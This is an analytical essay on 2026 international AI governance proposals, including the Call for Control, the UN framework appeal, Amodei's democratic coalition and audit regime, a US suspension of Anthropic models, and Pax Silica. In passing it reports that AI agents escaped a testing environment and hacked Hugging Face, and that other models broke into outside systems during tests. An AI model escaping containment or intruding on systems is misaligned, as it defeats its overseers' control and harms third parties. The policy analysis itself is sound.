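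The restriction is a bigger problem for AI than for climate science, however. Climate negotiators have a treaty and an annual conference where they can turn findings into commitments. The AI panel reports to a Dialogue that takes no decisions, so no UN body has the task of deciding what to do while the evidence is incomplete. The panel can at least choose its subjects, and on 21 September it released a brief on safety and the risk of losing human control of AI. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the Secretary-General welcomed both the brief and a new political initiative from Finland and Norway.

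### What the Call for Control asks

The initiative followed several AI security incidents and public warnings about the technology. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic and Meta then reported that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. In September a former Anthropic researcher warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and the heads of several AI companies called for slower development, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

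Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, compared AI companies to arms manufacturers. In Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), he argued that governments would have stepped in if three heads of defence companies had said they were losing control of what they made. Five days later, he and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a one-page statement at UN headquarters. The full text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has three clauses, each for a different audience.

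In the first clause, the leaders call on companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. This goes further than current practice, but only a legislature can make testing and evaluation mandatory, and the leaders didn't promise to legislate. They also didn't say who decides whether an evaluator is qualified and how much access is enough.

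The word "pre-deployment" leaves a larger gap. OpenAI's researchers were testing unreleased models when the agents broke into Hugging Face, so a rule requiring companies to test models before release would not have prevented that breach. To cover such cases, the clause would need to apply to the conditions under which companies train and test models as well as to the decision to release them.

Under the second clause, governments and regional organisations, such as the European Union, should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. A coalition could do all of this without waiting for the UN. Incident reporting would have mattered to Australia, one of the signatories, which had learned of the Medicare breach only that month. The promise of access to expertise responds to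 the governments that ranked capacity-building first, but the clause provides no money for it.

The third clause, on a universal agency, says UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" able to set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI systems cross capability thresholds. Some newspapers overstated this. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) described a body that would "verify compliance", whereas the leaders wrote "enable verification". An institution could enable verification by publishing methods or training inspectors, without sending out inspectors itself.

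Checking whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, unlike a compute threshold, requires testing the model. Suppose a company's new model can break into a hospital's network without help. Under the Call, independent evaluators would confirm the result, the company's government would share it with other governments, and the new institution would summon states to a meeting. They could meet before anyone had used the model to cause harm, which would be an improvement on today. But this depends on the evaluators having access to the model, and therefore on the law of the country where the company is based. For nearly every frontier model, that country is the United States or China.

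The leaders gave the institution no power to act once the states had met. The Hindustan Times noted that they did not create an agency or a compulsory testing regime, or specify the thresholds. They also chose not to ask for a pause or a slowdown, which several company heads had publicly favoured days before.

AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, objected that the approach is too slow. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argued in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that society is losing control of companies, not of a technology. He said a global agreement takes years to negotiate, while the EU and the American government could already enforce European AI law and the laws against computer intrusion, with prison sentences or fines in the billions. His criticism applies most directly to the European Commission, which signed the Call and already has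 its own rules to enforce. Enforcing existing law doesn't help Kenya or Moldova, which also signed but have little power over an American company. Requesting an international institution may be the most useful thing they can do.

### Who signed

Twenty-two leaders and ministers signed at the launch. They represent 20 countries and the European Commission, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Stanciuc gives the number of countries as 21, probably by counting Finland twice. Most of the 20 are democracies, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and South Africa. But the foreign ministers of Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, both monarchies, also signed, as did the president of Kazakhstan, which has an authoritarian government.

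Any state willing to sign can join the group, so it is not a values-based coalition. Stubb has said he wants the United States and China to sign eventually. The mixed membership supports the claim, made in the debate over an agency modelled on the one for atomic energy, that governments with different political systems can still agree about extreme risks. The support is limited, because signing required almost nothing of these governments. An agreement to let foreign evaluators into a laboratory in Abu Dhabi would be much better evidence.

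The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign the Call, and their absence matters more than the mix of countries that did. Of the five producers whose support Belfield's chip agreement would need, only the Netherlands signed. The signatories can ask for an institution, but they could not enforce its rules on the countries that matter most.

Europe was divided as well. Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission, but leaders of only eight of the EU's 27 member states signed, and France, Italy and Poland were not among them. Britain did not sign either, which is odd because its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement through the G20.

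The statement remains open to other leaders, but France appears not to have signed it. France put its effort into a separate text, the Paris Call for AI safety and security, which it signed on 9 November with Canada, Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands. Those five countries had all signed the September statement, so its sponsors evidently didn't regard the French text as a rival.

Companies signed the Paris text, unlike the September one. Ten AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google and Meta did not sign, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce the promises. Two weeks later, French President Emmanuel Macron said that 18 heads of state and government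 and 11 AI leaders had joined.

### An institution of uncertain shape

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to the Turkish outlet Anews. The Greek site Infocom reports that Stubb told Politico he would personally like a new UN body similar to the IAEA, but was leaving the form open because some governments have reservations about the United Nations. Støre also said that the G7 and the G20 could serve as more focused forums, and asked both to do more.

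Leaving open the choice between a G20 committee and a UN agency is a sensible way to collect signatures, because a government that distrusts one body can support the Call and hope for the other. But governments will disagree again as soon as anyone drafts a statute, since the two institutions would have different members and different voting rules. The comparison with the IAEA also overstates what the Call proposes, which includes neither inspectors nor referral to the Security Council.

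Stubb said three dangers worried him most: biological weapons made with AI's help, cyberattacks by AI agents, and autonomous systems that kill. The UN's current bodies can discuss the first two only outside military use, and they can hardly discuss the third at all. A new institution built on "existing international mechanisms" would start with that restriction unless governments decided to remove it. The states with the most advanced military AI would have the strongest reasons to oppose removing it.

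### Guterres's appeal at Bridgetown

Guterres took up the idea two months later, at a special summit on AI safety that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown on 23 November. He asked member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight. He suggested they could start by agreeing on shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to HeadTopics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*.

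By the end of the summit, the request had softened. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that the closing call from Bridgetown was for member states "to begin discussions" on such a framework. They could easily begin within a year, but finishing in that time would be remarkable, since even the IAEA's statute took almost three years.

Much of what Guterres proposed was close to Costa Rica's list. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) describes comparable assessments, common terminology, shared lessons from serious incidents, and help for countries that want to test AI systems in their own conditions. Guterres said that a UN-supported capacity-building network now had 27 centres in five regions, and he has proposed a global fund to go with it. He didn't assume that every country would adopt the same rules. The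 second Dialogue and the review of the Global Digital Compact already give governments occasions to agree on such a framework, and they could plausibly do so by late 2027, although independent oversight is the difficult part.

Speakers at the summit responded sympathetically but had different priorities. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that the horse had already bolted and that only governments willing to legislate could rein in the concentration of power. Macron proposed making agreement with the Paris Call's principles a condition of access to markets. That would put real pressure on companies, but it is a coalition's method, since the countries with large markets would set the terms. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, agreed that AI was in some ways moving faster than safety, and added that it needed to spread faster through poorer countries.

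The American government has preferred a voluntary approach. In September, President Trump brought together technology executives, who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. Guterres's departure at the end of December 2026 also weakens the appeal. He said he would advise his successor to make AI a priority, but governments had not yet chosen that person when he spoke, and the successor will be free to ignore the advice.

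### Whether agreement needs a disaster

If governments will sign statements but not accept inspections, their interests may have to change first. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a research paper for the London think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that rapid progress may become possible only after an AI crisis. They think the United States has no incentive to restrain its own industry through a treaty, and that China can't accept outside access to confidential model weights. Better summits won't change either country's position, but a crisis could, because it shortens the time for decisions and makes it harder for any one party to block them.

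The researchers neither want a crisis nor claim that one would be enough. They argue that the result depends on whether people see the event as a shared threat, whether someone's authority to respond is accepted, whether institutions already exist to carry out decisions, and whether the main players' incentives align long enough for reforms to last.

Their strongest example is the financial crisis of 2007–08. Banks failed in all the major economies at once, and officials understood how the crisis was spreading. Within a few years governments had created the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system, and agreed on the Basel III rules, which require banks to hold more capital. Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 already existed, so governments did not have to create a way to coordinate during the crisis.

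The other two cases went less well. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally, because no institution had jurisdiction. COVID-19 is harder to reconcile with the theory. It killed more than 7 million people by the official count, and estimates of excess deaths run from 19 million to 36 million. It reached every country, and the World Health Organization already had emergency procedures and used them, but governments still mostly acted on their own.

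Neither the scale of a disaster nor the existence of an agency guarantees cooperation. Governments' incentives and their diagnosis of the cause seem to matter more, and in both respects an AI crisis could easily resemble the pandemic more than the bank failures. If a model trained in one country shut down hospitals in another, the second country would suffer most of the harm, and the two governments might disagree about whether the developer, a user or the model itself was to blame. The developer would hold most of the evidence. Wilkinson and colleagues themselves describe governments that can no longer agree on basic facts, which would make it hard to agree on the cause when agreement was most urgent.

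The events of 2026 are a small test of the paper's theory, which was published in March, before the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches. Within about two months of OpenAI's disclosure in July, 20 countries had signed the Call, and senior American and Chinese officials had promised further talks on AI safety. Governments therefore acted without a catastrophe, and Støre attributed his own decision to warnings from the industry rather than to harm already done. But governments produced only statements, talks and a voluntary code, which is roughly what the paper would predict for incidents that did little damage. The theory is hard to refute on this point, because its defenders can always answer that an event that produced no binding rules was too small to count as a crisis.

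A crisis might also favour a coalition over a universal agency. In the 2008 financial crisis, the G20 took charge, and poorer countries hurt by the collapse had little say in the new rules. The main counterexample is Chernobyl. After the 1986 accident, governments quickly agreed on nuclear safety conventions through the IAEA, which already existed and could host the negotiations. However, the stronger inspection protocol that followed the discoveries in Iraq took six years.

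For this reason Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare now, with draft treaties they could adopt quickly, agreed red lines, and AI safety institutes that have a formal role in emergencies. The convening power in the Call for Control fits this advice and improves on it, because it could bring governments together after a failed safety test, before anyone was hurt. Governments would still have to agree beforehand on which test and what score would trigger a meeting, and the United States and China would have to attend.

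## Amodei's proposed coalition of democracies

A coalition of democracies could begin without China's consent. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, sets out the fullest recent plan for one in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026. He thinks that if current trends last another year or two, AI will probably amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and he wants democracies to organise before then.

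### Earlier technology alliances

Western governments have run a joint technology embargo before. From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies agreed, through a Paris committee known as CoCom, on lists of goods they would not sell to the Soviet bloc. No treaty bound the members, and each enforced the lists through its own law. In the early 1980s companies in two member countries, Japan and Norway, sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. The public learned of the sales only in 1987.

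Later proposals made democracy the condition of membership. In 2020 Jared Cohen and Richard Fontaine suggested in *Foreign Affairs* that a group of "techno-democracies" coordinate their policies on technologies such as AI and semiconductors. (Amodei thanks Fontaine for comments on his essay.) France and Canada launched the Global Partnership on AI the same year, and the United States and the European Union set up a Trade and Technology Council the following year. By 2021 at least 60 countries had some kind of AI policy, according to Brookings' *Strengthening international cooperation on AI*. Neither the partnership nor the council required its members to have AI models tested before release, but Amodei's coalition would ask for that and much more.

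### The six elements

Amodei first proposes that coalition members freely share advanced chips and the machines that make them, and work together to keep both from adversaries. Pax Silica already pursues this aim in part. He also wants the United States to tighten its controls on sales to China, and American allies to adopt similar ones.

Members would also coordinate their rules on AI's risks, so that companies would face compatible standards across member states and regulators could learn from one another. Their police and intelligence agencies would jointly track misuse, such as terrorists' attempts to build biological weapons with AI.

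Coalition members would use trade and regulatory policy to spread AI's economic gains faster. In Amodei's example, if members matched their drug approval rules, AI-designed drugs could reach patients in several countries sooner. He adds that the coalition could help bring such benefits to developing countries.

Under mutual defence, members would protect each other with AI and against adversaries' AI. They would share intelligence and make sure that together they produced enough cyberdefences, drones and classified computing power.

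Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards at home. The safeguards Amodei proposes include a ban on using fully autonomous weapons domestically and a right for anyone facing government action to use AI as capable as the government's.

Finally, they would cooperate on economic policy, because mass unemployment in one country can spread to others.

A country might want some of the six elements but not others. Austria and Ireland, for example, are democracies with a policy of military neutrality, so they could easily accept common safety tests but not a promise of mutual defence. Amodei offers the elements as possible goals and does not say whether a member could choose only some of them.

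Amodei wants the coalition to start with "ideologically aligned democracies" and then admit less naturally aligned countries that are willing to meet its standards. Ideally, the whole world would eventually join. A monarchy could apparently qualify without holding elections if it tested its models, guarded its chips and gave up AI-powered surveillance. Amodei names no body to judge whether a country has met the standards, and there would be pressure to be lenient with one that offered cheap energy and large data centres. The coalition would also have no authority over its members, since he describes it as coordination among sovereign states, each with "full authority over its own affairs".

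### The audit regime

The safety rules that Amodei wants other countries to match are modelled on aviation, where a regulator can ground an aircraft that fails its tests. His company, Anthropic, published a detailed version for the American government alongside the essay. The summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, limits the rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the same figure that European law uses. The rules apply only if the developer also earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

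Evaluators would check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, carry out serious cyberattacks, escape its developer's control, or automate AI research enough to make the other three dangers worse.

The developer would run its own tests first and publish a summary. It would then have to engage at least one outside evaluator, with no financial ties to the company, to publish a review. To stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators, Anthropic proposes a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to developers, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Developers would report serious safety incidents within 15 days and publish a risk report at least every six months. The government could block the release of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Fines for violations would depend on the company's worldwide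 revenue.

If the Medicare breach had counted as a serious incident, OpenAI would have had to report it within 15 days, but to an American agency. Australia would have heard sooner only if the coalition had required that agency to pass the report on. Amodei asks for compatible standards, which require less than mutual recognition, where one country accepts another's test as its own. A model could therefore pass in the United States and fail in France, and its misuse elsewhere could still harm French people.

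Like the Call for Control, the blocking power would not cover models still in testing. Amodei went further in a second essay that September. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, quotes him asking for "permanent embedded evaluators" inside frontier laboratories, who could watch models during development.

### Anthropic's commercial interest

Anthropic would profit from parts of this plan. It sells frontier models that compete with cheaper Chinese ones, and it filed draft paperwork for a stock market listing in early June 2026, days before the essay appeared.

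Yao Xu and Guo Borui, of Fudan University in Shanghai, argue in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) that Anthropic already pays for extensive safety testing. They say a law requiring such testing would therefore cost the company little while burdening start-ups, universities and open-source developers. The American Conservative, on the American right, similarly charges that the result would be a cartel.

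The thresholds address much of this, because universities and most start-ups don't earn $500 million from AI or spend $1 billion a year on developing it. The chip controls are a clearer case of self-interest, because they would directly restrain Anthropic's Chinese rivals. Anthropic also wants the American government to promote exports of American AI and to make it clearly illegal to copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers. But the company's framework would also let the government stop Anthropic's own products.

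### The argument and its premises

The case for the coalition depends on four claims:

- AI will decide which nations hold power.
- Democracies can be trusted with that power more than autocracies can.
- Denying chips to adversaries will preserve the democracies' lead.
- The benefits of membership will draw other countries in.

Amodei imagines a country with 100 million AI "geniuses" that assigns ten million to military strategy, ten million to weapons research, and so on. He compares a nation even three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies how technologies spread, makes the best objection. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he points out that electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mainly through communications, transport and logistics.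 A country could likewise invent the best AI and still be slow to use it.

One of Ding's readers replied that Ding does not take seriously the chance that AI will improve massively in a short time, partly by improving itself. Evidence from computer security supports the reader. With early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026). They did not need to build a factory or retrain an army first. But drones and ships still have to be manufactured, and China is very good at manufacturing. Amodei's claim is therefore more convincing for cyber power than for military power in general.

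Anthropic trusts democracies more than dictatorships because AI could remove a limit on dictators' power. Dictators have needed people to watch and arrest other people, and those people can refuse or be too few. The company cites China's use of facial recognition and biometric data in Xinjiang as an early case of AI removing this limit. But Amodei also warns that an elected government could misuse the same tools. He fears that a drone army would obey unlawful orders that soldiers might refuse, and he doubts that either governments or companies can safely be given full control of AI.

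Amodei would make safeguards a condition of membership. Democracies do have courts, elections and newspapers that can expose abuse, but the United States would not yet meet his conditions. He notes that current American law allows personal data bought from private companies to be analyzed in bulk for surveillance and law enforcement, a loophole he wants closed. If the founders exempted themselves from such requirements, they would find it hard to impose them on later members.

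Anthropic thinks tighter chip controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. It cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, produces only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Ding objects that controls push China to build its own advanced chips and supply chains, which would protect it from later controls. Ding also argues that controls undermine cooperation on safety, especially if rivals ever need to verify each other's conduct through features inside the chips.

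Anthropic replies that China was subsidising its chip industry years before the controls began, and that executives at Chinese AI companies say a shortage of chips is a main constraint. Both sides could be right, since the controls could slow Chinese AI in the short term and strengthen China's chip industry later. If transformative AI arrives by 2028, a two-year delay is very valuable, even if it leads to a stronger Chinese chip industry in 2035. Ding expects transformative AI to take much longer, which makes that trade-off harder to justify. The recent pace of AI progress supports Anthropic's timeline, but even by Anthropic's account, Chinese models were only several months behind, partly because of smuggled chips, data centres abroad and copying.

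As for the benefits of membership, Michael McFaul, in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, doubts that developing countries will sort themselves into blocs. If Chinese companies offer cheaper AI models, or money for roads and airports, he expects these countries to ignore American lectures about communism. About 70% of the adapted models on Hugging Face already derive from Chinese ones, according to the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*.

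A defender of the coalition can answer that free models are less capable than the most advanced ones. Anthropic observes that Chinese companies increasingly keep their best models to themselves. Coalition members would also control most of the world's supply of advanced chips, which would matter a lot to a country planning giant data centres, such as the United Arab Emirates. A poorer country that only wants a decent chatbot for its schools could do without the coalition.

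### Jordan Ryan's critique

Two days after the essay appeared, Jordan Ryan's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026) accepted Amodei's account of the danger and his case for binding rules but rejected his international plan. Ryan, who writes on UN reform for the Toda Peace Institute, makes three main objections.

An engineered disease or an AI system that escaped human control would endanger people both inside and outside the coalition. Ryan concludes that risks with global consequences need global governance, for effectiveness as well as fairness.

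That conclusion is a little hasty, because a global risk can have a local source. Most frontier models come from the United States, which would be in the coalition. If the coalition made American models safer, people in Bolivia would benefit even if Bolivia didn't join. The objection is much stronger for China, whose models the coalition would not test.

Ryan's argument about verification addresses that gap. Inspectors need access to the places where the risks are, and a group chosen for its mutual trust can inspect only countries that already trust one another. The nuclear treaties were designed for rivals as well as friends. Ryan admits that such agreements can fail, as in 2001, when the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention after years of negotiation. Ryan sees this as a reason to start designing verification early. The advice is good,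 but the 2001 talks were open to rivals and still produced no inspections.

The objection about legitimacy is that countries should have some part in writing rules they are expected to follow. Amodei's essay mentions developing countries once, as possible recipients of benefits. Yet many have weak cyberdefences and hospitals that could not cope with a sudden epidemic, so they may suffer most if the rules fail. Ryan adds that excluding countries is especially damaging for democracies, because they base their claim to authority on the idea that people should have a say in how they are governed.

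Amodei's supporters could reply that any country that meets the coalition's standards can join, but the founders would write those standards before other countries joined. Supporters could also say that many governments at the UN do not represent their own people, so giving every state a seat would not give everyone affected a voice. That is true, but Kenya and Brazil are democracies, and their citizens might also have no say in the first draft of the standards.

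Legitimacy also affects enforcement. The coalition could test American models without outsiders' help. It would need that help most to stop smuggling, the part of the plan that most depends on exclusion, because this would require customs officers in places such as Malaysia and access to the records of data centres there. A government that had no say in the rules, and whose businesses lose money because of them, has little reason to search hard for smuggling.

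Ryan proposes four steps:

- The UN General Assembly should begin a process on verifying frontier AI before the next major leap in capability.
- The states most exposed to biological and cyber risks should have a central part in setting standards for testing and reporting.
- Designers of verification should draw on arms control to make methods that work between governments that distrust each other.
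- The authority to certify the most dangerous systems, and to restrict them where necessary, should belong to a body whose legitimacy extends beyond any one coalition.

The first three could begin with meetings and research, but Ryan does not explain why the United States would agree to the last.

### Responses from China

Yao and Guo object to the plan's values as well as its profits. They argue that by tying technical standards to ideology, Amodei moves his company closer to American national strategy. They note that he would ban fully autonomous weapons only at home, although the weapons are also dangerous abroad. Amodei reasons that democracies may need such weapons against an invader, as in Ukraine. That is a serious argument for a military alliance, but it is unlikely to reassure a country that the alliance regards as an adversary.

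Others in China prefer a single worldwide framework. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who called existing regional and bilateral agreements on AI "fragmented" and less effective than they should be. President Xi Jinping has asked for a "consensus-based global governance framework". This would serve China's interests, since China could veto anything that truly required consensus.

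In practice, a lead for democracies would mostly belong to a handful of American companies, and some people distrust the companies more than the governments. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, who wants the most advanced AI to be open and cheap for everyone and does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide that.

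In his September essay, Amodei urged American companies to slow down and saw cooperation with China as a way to gain time for safety work. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance, according to The Straits Times' *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*. A letter to the same newspaper, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), argued that Amodei could not expect China to negotiate after he had called it a "grave danger".

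Anthropic argues that talks with China will go best when the United States has a large lead. The Chinese responses suggest that pursuing that lead makes talks harder, though not impossible. The two governments discussed setting up an AI dialogue that same month, while American chip controls were in force.

### Eighteen days without access

The coalition's other members would depend on the United States for most of their frontier AI. They faced a test of that dependence within days of the essay's publication.

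On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and the company's own foreign staff, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Because Anthropic could not separate users by nationality, it switched off both models for everyone. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), officials gave no detailed reason but seemed worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The company considered the flaw minor and said that other public models could find the same software vulnerabilities.

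The order made no distinction between allies and adversaries. The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* (2026) reported that organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in health care, power and water, had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in their systems before the order. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch, but under the order's wording, the British officials who had done that work lost access along with everyone else.

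Allied leaders reacted cautiously in public. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, told reporters that the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify" (Chan, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, 2026). Macron accepted that there was a security risk but called the decision "a bad thing" in some respects. G7 leaders discussed a scheme to let "trusted partners", either countries or companies, use advanced American models (techpartner.news, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, 2026).

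The government first allowed a group of approved organisations to use Mythos again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after the order, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had agreed to take further steps against misuse. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the government had worked with the company to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

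The interruption was short, and nothing suggests that it was meant to punish allies. A coalition might also want to withdraw a dangerous model quickly. But members of a working coalition would expect some warning and a chance to see the evidence, and would probably want exemptions for their hospitals and power companies, while allied governments had no right to any of these.

Amodei's essay promises coalition members chips and chipmaking equipment but doesn't guarantee them access to models, and full national authority would leave the United States free to issue the same order again. Anthropic responded that it still wanted governments to be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Such a process would protect the company from arbitrary orders, but foreign members would need a separate commitment from the United States to consult them, preferably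 a treaty.

### The lunch at Évian

On 17 June, five days after the order, Amodei presented his case in person to the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democratic economies. The leaders were having lunch with about a dozen technology executives at their summit in Évian, France. It was only the second time a G7 summit had included a formal session between the leaders and company representatives, according to Kirton's *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (2026).

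Amodei urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter". A source told CNBC that he proposed cooperation on access to frontier models and trade in chips, and that he wanted to exclude China (PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules*, 2026). His essay had not included access to models.

Press reports described the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as united behind a US-led coalition, but their statements differed. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asked for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with other democracies. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an international forum to set "globally accepted standards for testing", according to Ya Libnan's *New global order* (2026). Altman's description could apply to a universal body almost as well as to a coalition.

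Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, was wary. He told Politico, in *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026), that a country could make itself "unassailable" abroad by owning and enforcing the standards. Mistral competes with the American companies, so he too has an interest, but a standards body led by the United States could well favour American developers' methods.

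The leaders adopted very little of this. They issued nine joint statements at the summit, and frontier AI received one paragraph in the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026). In that paragraph, they asked finance ministers and central bankers to keep discussing AI's opportunities and risks, and a group of cyber experts to share more information. The paragraph does not mention a coalition, chip policy or model tests. Macron went further in his closing remarks, announcing that "a number of democracies" would build a platform to set common standards (Macron, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron*, 2026). Ministers were to finalise the work in September.

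Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, argues in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) that the governments should accept the companies' offer of standards. But he says governments and civil society must help write the standards, and somebody must enforce them, because if compliance is voluntary the result is "only a suggestion, not a standard".

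Wheeler's main precedent is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in 1989 to fight money laundering. A country on its blacklist has trouble doing business with foreign banks, even though the task force has no army or court. He also cites the Basel rules on bank capital, which national regulators enforce. (He credits G7 leaders with founding the Basel Committee after 2008, but it dates from 1974.) Both cases support the idea that a small group can write effective rules. The blacklist also shows that governments will often follow rules they had no part in writing if the penalty is severe enough, which weakens Ryan's practical point about legitimacy.

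However, Wheeler mostly wants standards for how AI companies treat competitors, including fair access to computing power, and audits to check that they comply, whereas Amodei wants tests for catastrophic risks. A coalition could enforce both, but companies that welcome common safety tests may fight rules that open their infrastructure to rivals.

The contacts made at Évian led to the Paris meeting of 9 November. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the Paris Call's signatories promised a common framework for evaluating models and a public collection of test results. They gave special attention to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, which largely match three of Amodei's four risks. But the text has no chip controls. The United States, which was supposed to lead the coalition, did not sign,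 although its treasury secretary attended.

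## Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

The United States stayed out of the Paris Call but has been building its own group, Pax Silica. The State Department launched it in December 2025, and it brings governments together to secure the chips, minerals, energy and ports that AI depends on. China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026. Neither group's stated aims include testing AI models before release.

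### The Pax Silica declaration

Seven countries signed the founding declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025: the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. *The Pax Silica Declaration* (2025), published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, is short and general. The signatories encourage partnerships in areas ranging from minerals and energy to semiconductors and frontier models. They intend to cooperate in screening foreign investment and will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. The declaration is not binding, and verbs such as "believe", "seek" and "endeavor" leave governments free to do very little.

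The declaration never mentions democracy or human rights. Its closest thing to an entry condition is a preference for partners and suppliers "committed to fair market practices". It also criticizes dumping, overcapacity and "non-market practices", which are standard American complaints about China, though it names no country. According to the Taipei Times (2025), the State Department described the group as a "positive-sum partnership" rather than an attempt to isolate anyone. The newspaper also reported that China's dominance in rare earths was a key reason for the group.

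Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026 and India in February. At the second summit, in Washington on 25 and 26 June, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Panama and the European Union signed. Tanner and colleagues counted 24 signatories after these additions. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, counted 25 by August in *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026).

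### Capability as the entry test

A country can join Pax Silica without being a democracy. The members include Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, where voters do not choose the government, and Kazakhstan, which is authoritarian. Taiwan is a democracy and makes most of the world's leading chips, but it is not a signatory, probably because most of the members do not recognise it as a state. It endorsed the declaration's principles in a separate joint statement with the United States, according to Focus Taiwan.

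Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, calls it a "real coalition of capabilities" in The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals* (2026). The membership fits that description, since the Netherlands has the machines that print advanced chips, Chile has minerals, Panama has ports, and the Gulf states have energy and money to invest. In return, members hope for better treatment from Washington. Saeed Al Hajeri, the Emirati minister who signed, said his country would get access to technology that many countries lack and faster American approval of its investments.

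American officials speak of shared values, but they mean mostly economic ones. Christopher Landau, the deputy secretary of state, contrasted the members' combined strengths with those of a "command economy" (The Free Press Journal's *US Launches Pax Silica Initiative To Strengthen Cooperation In AI*). The declaration includes no test of a candidate's commitment to free markets either. Pax Silica is best understood as a group of states with common interests, most of which happen to be democracies. It shares one aim with Amodei's coalition, whose members would share chips, but it has neither his safety rules nor his ban on AI-powered repression.

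### The statement on AI opportunity

At the June summit, the United States and 34 other governments also signed a separate statement, and some press reports confused its signatories with Pax Silica's members. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026), for example, said the group had 35 members, while noting that Bahrain had signed the statement without being admitted.

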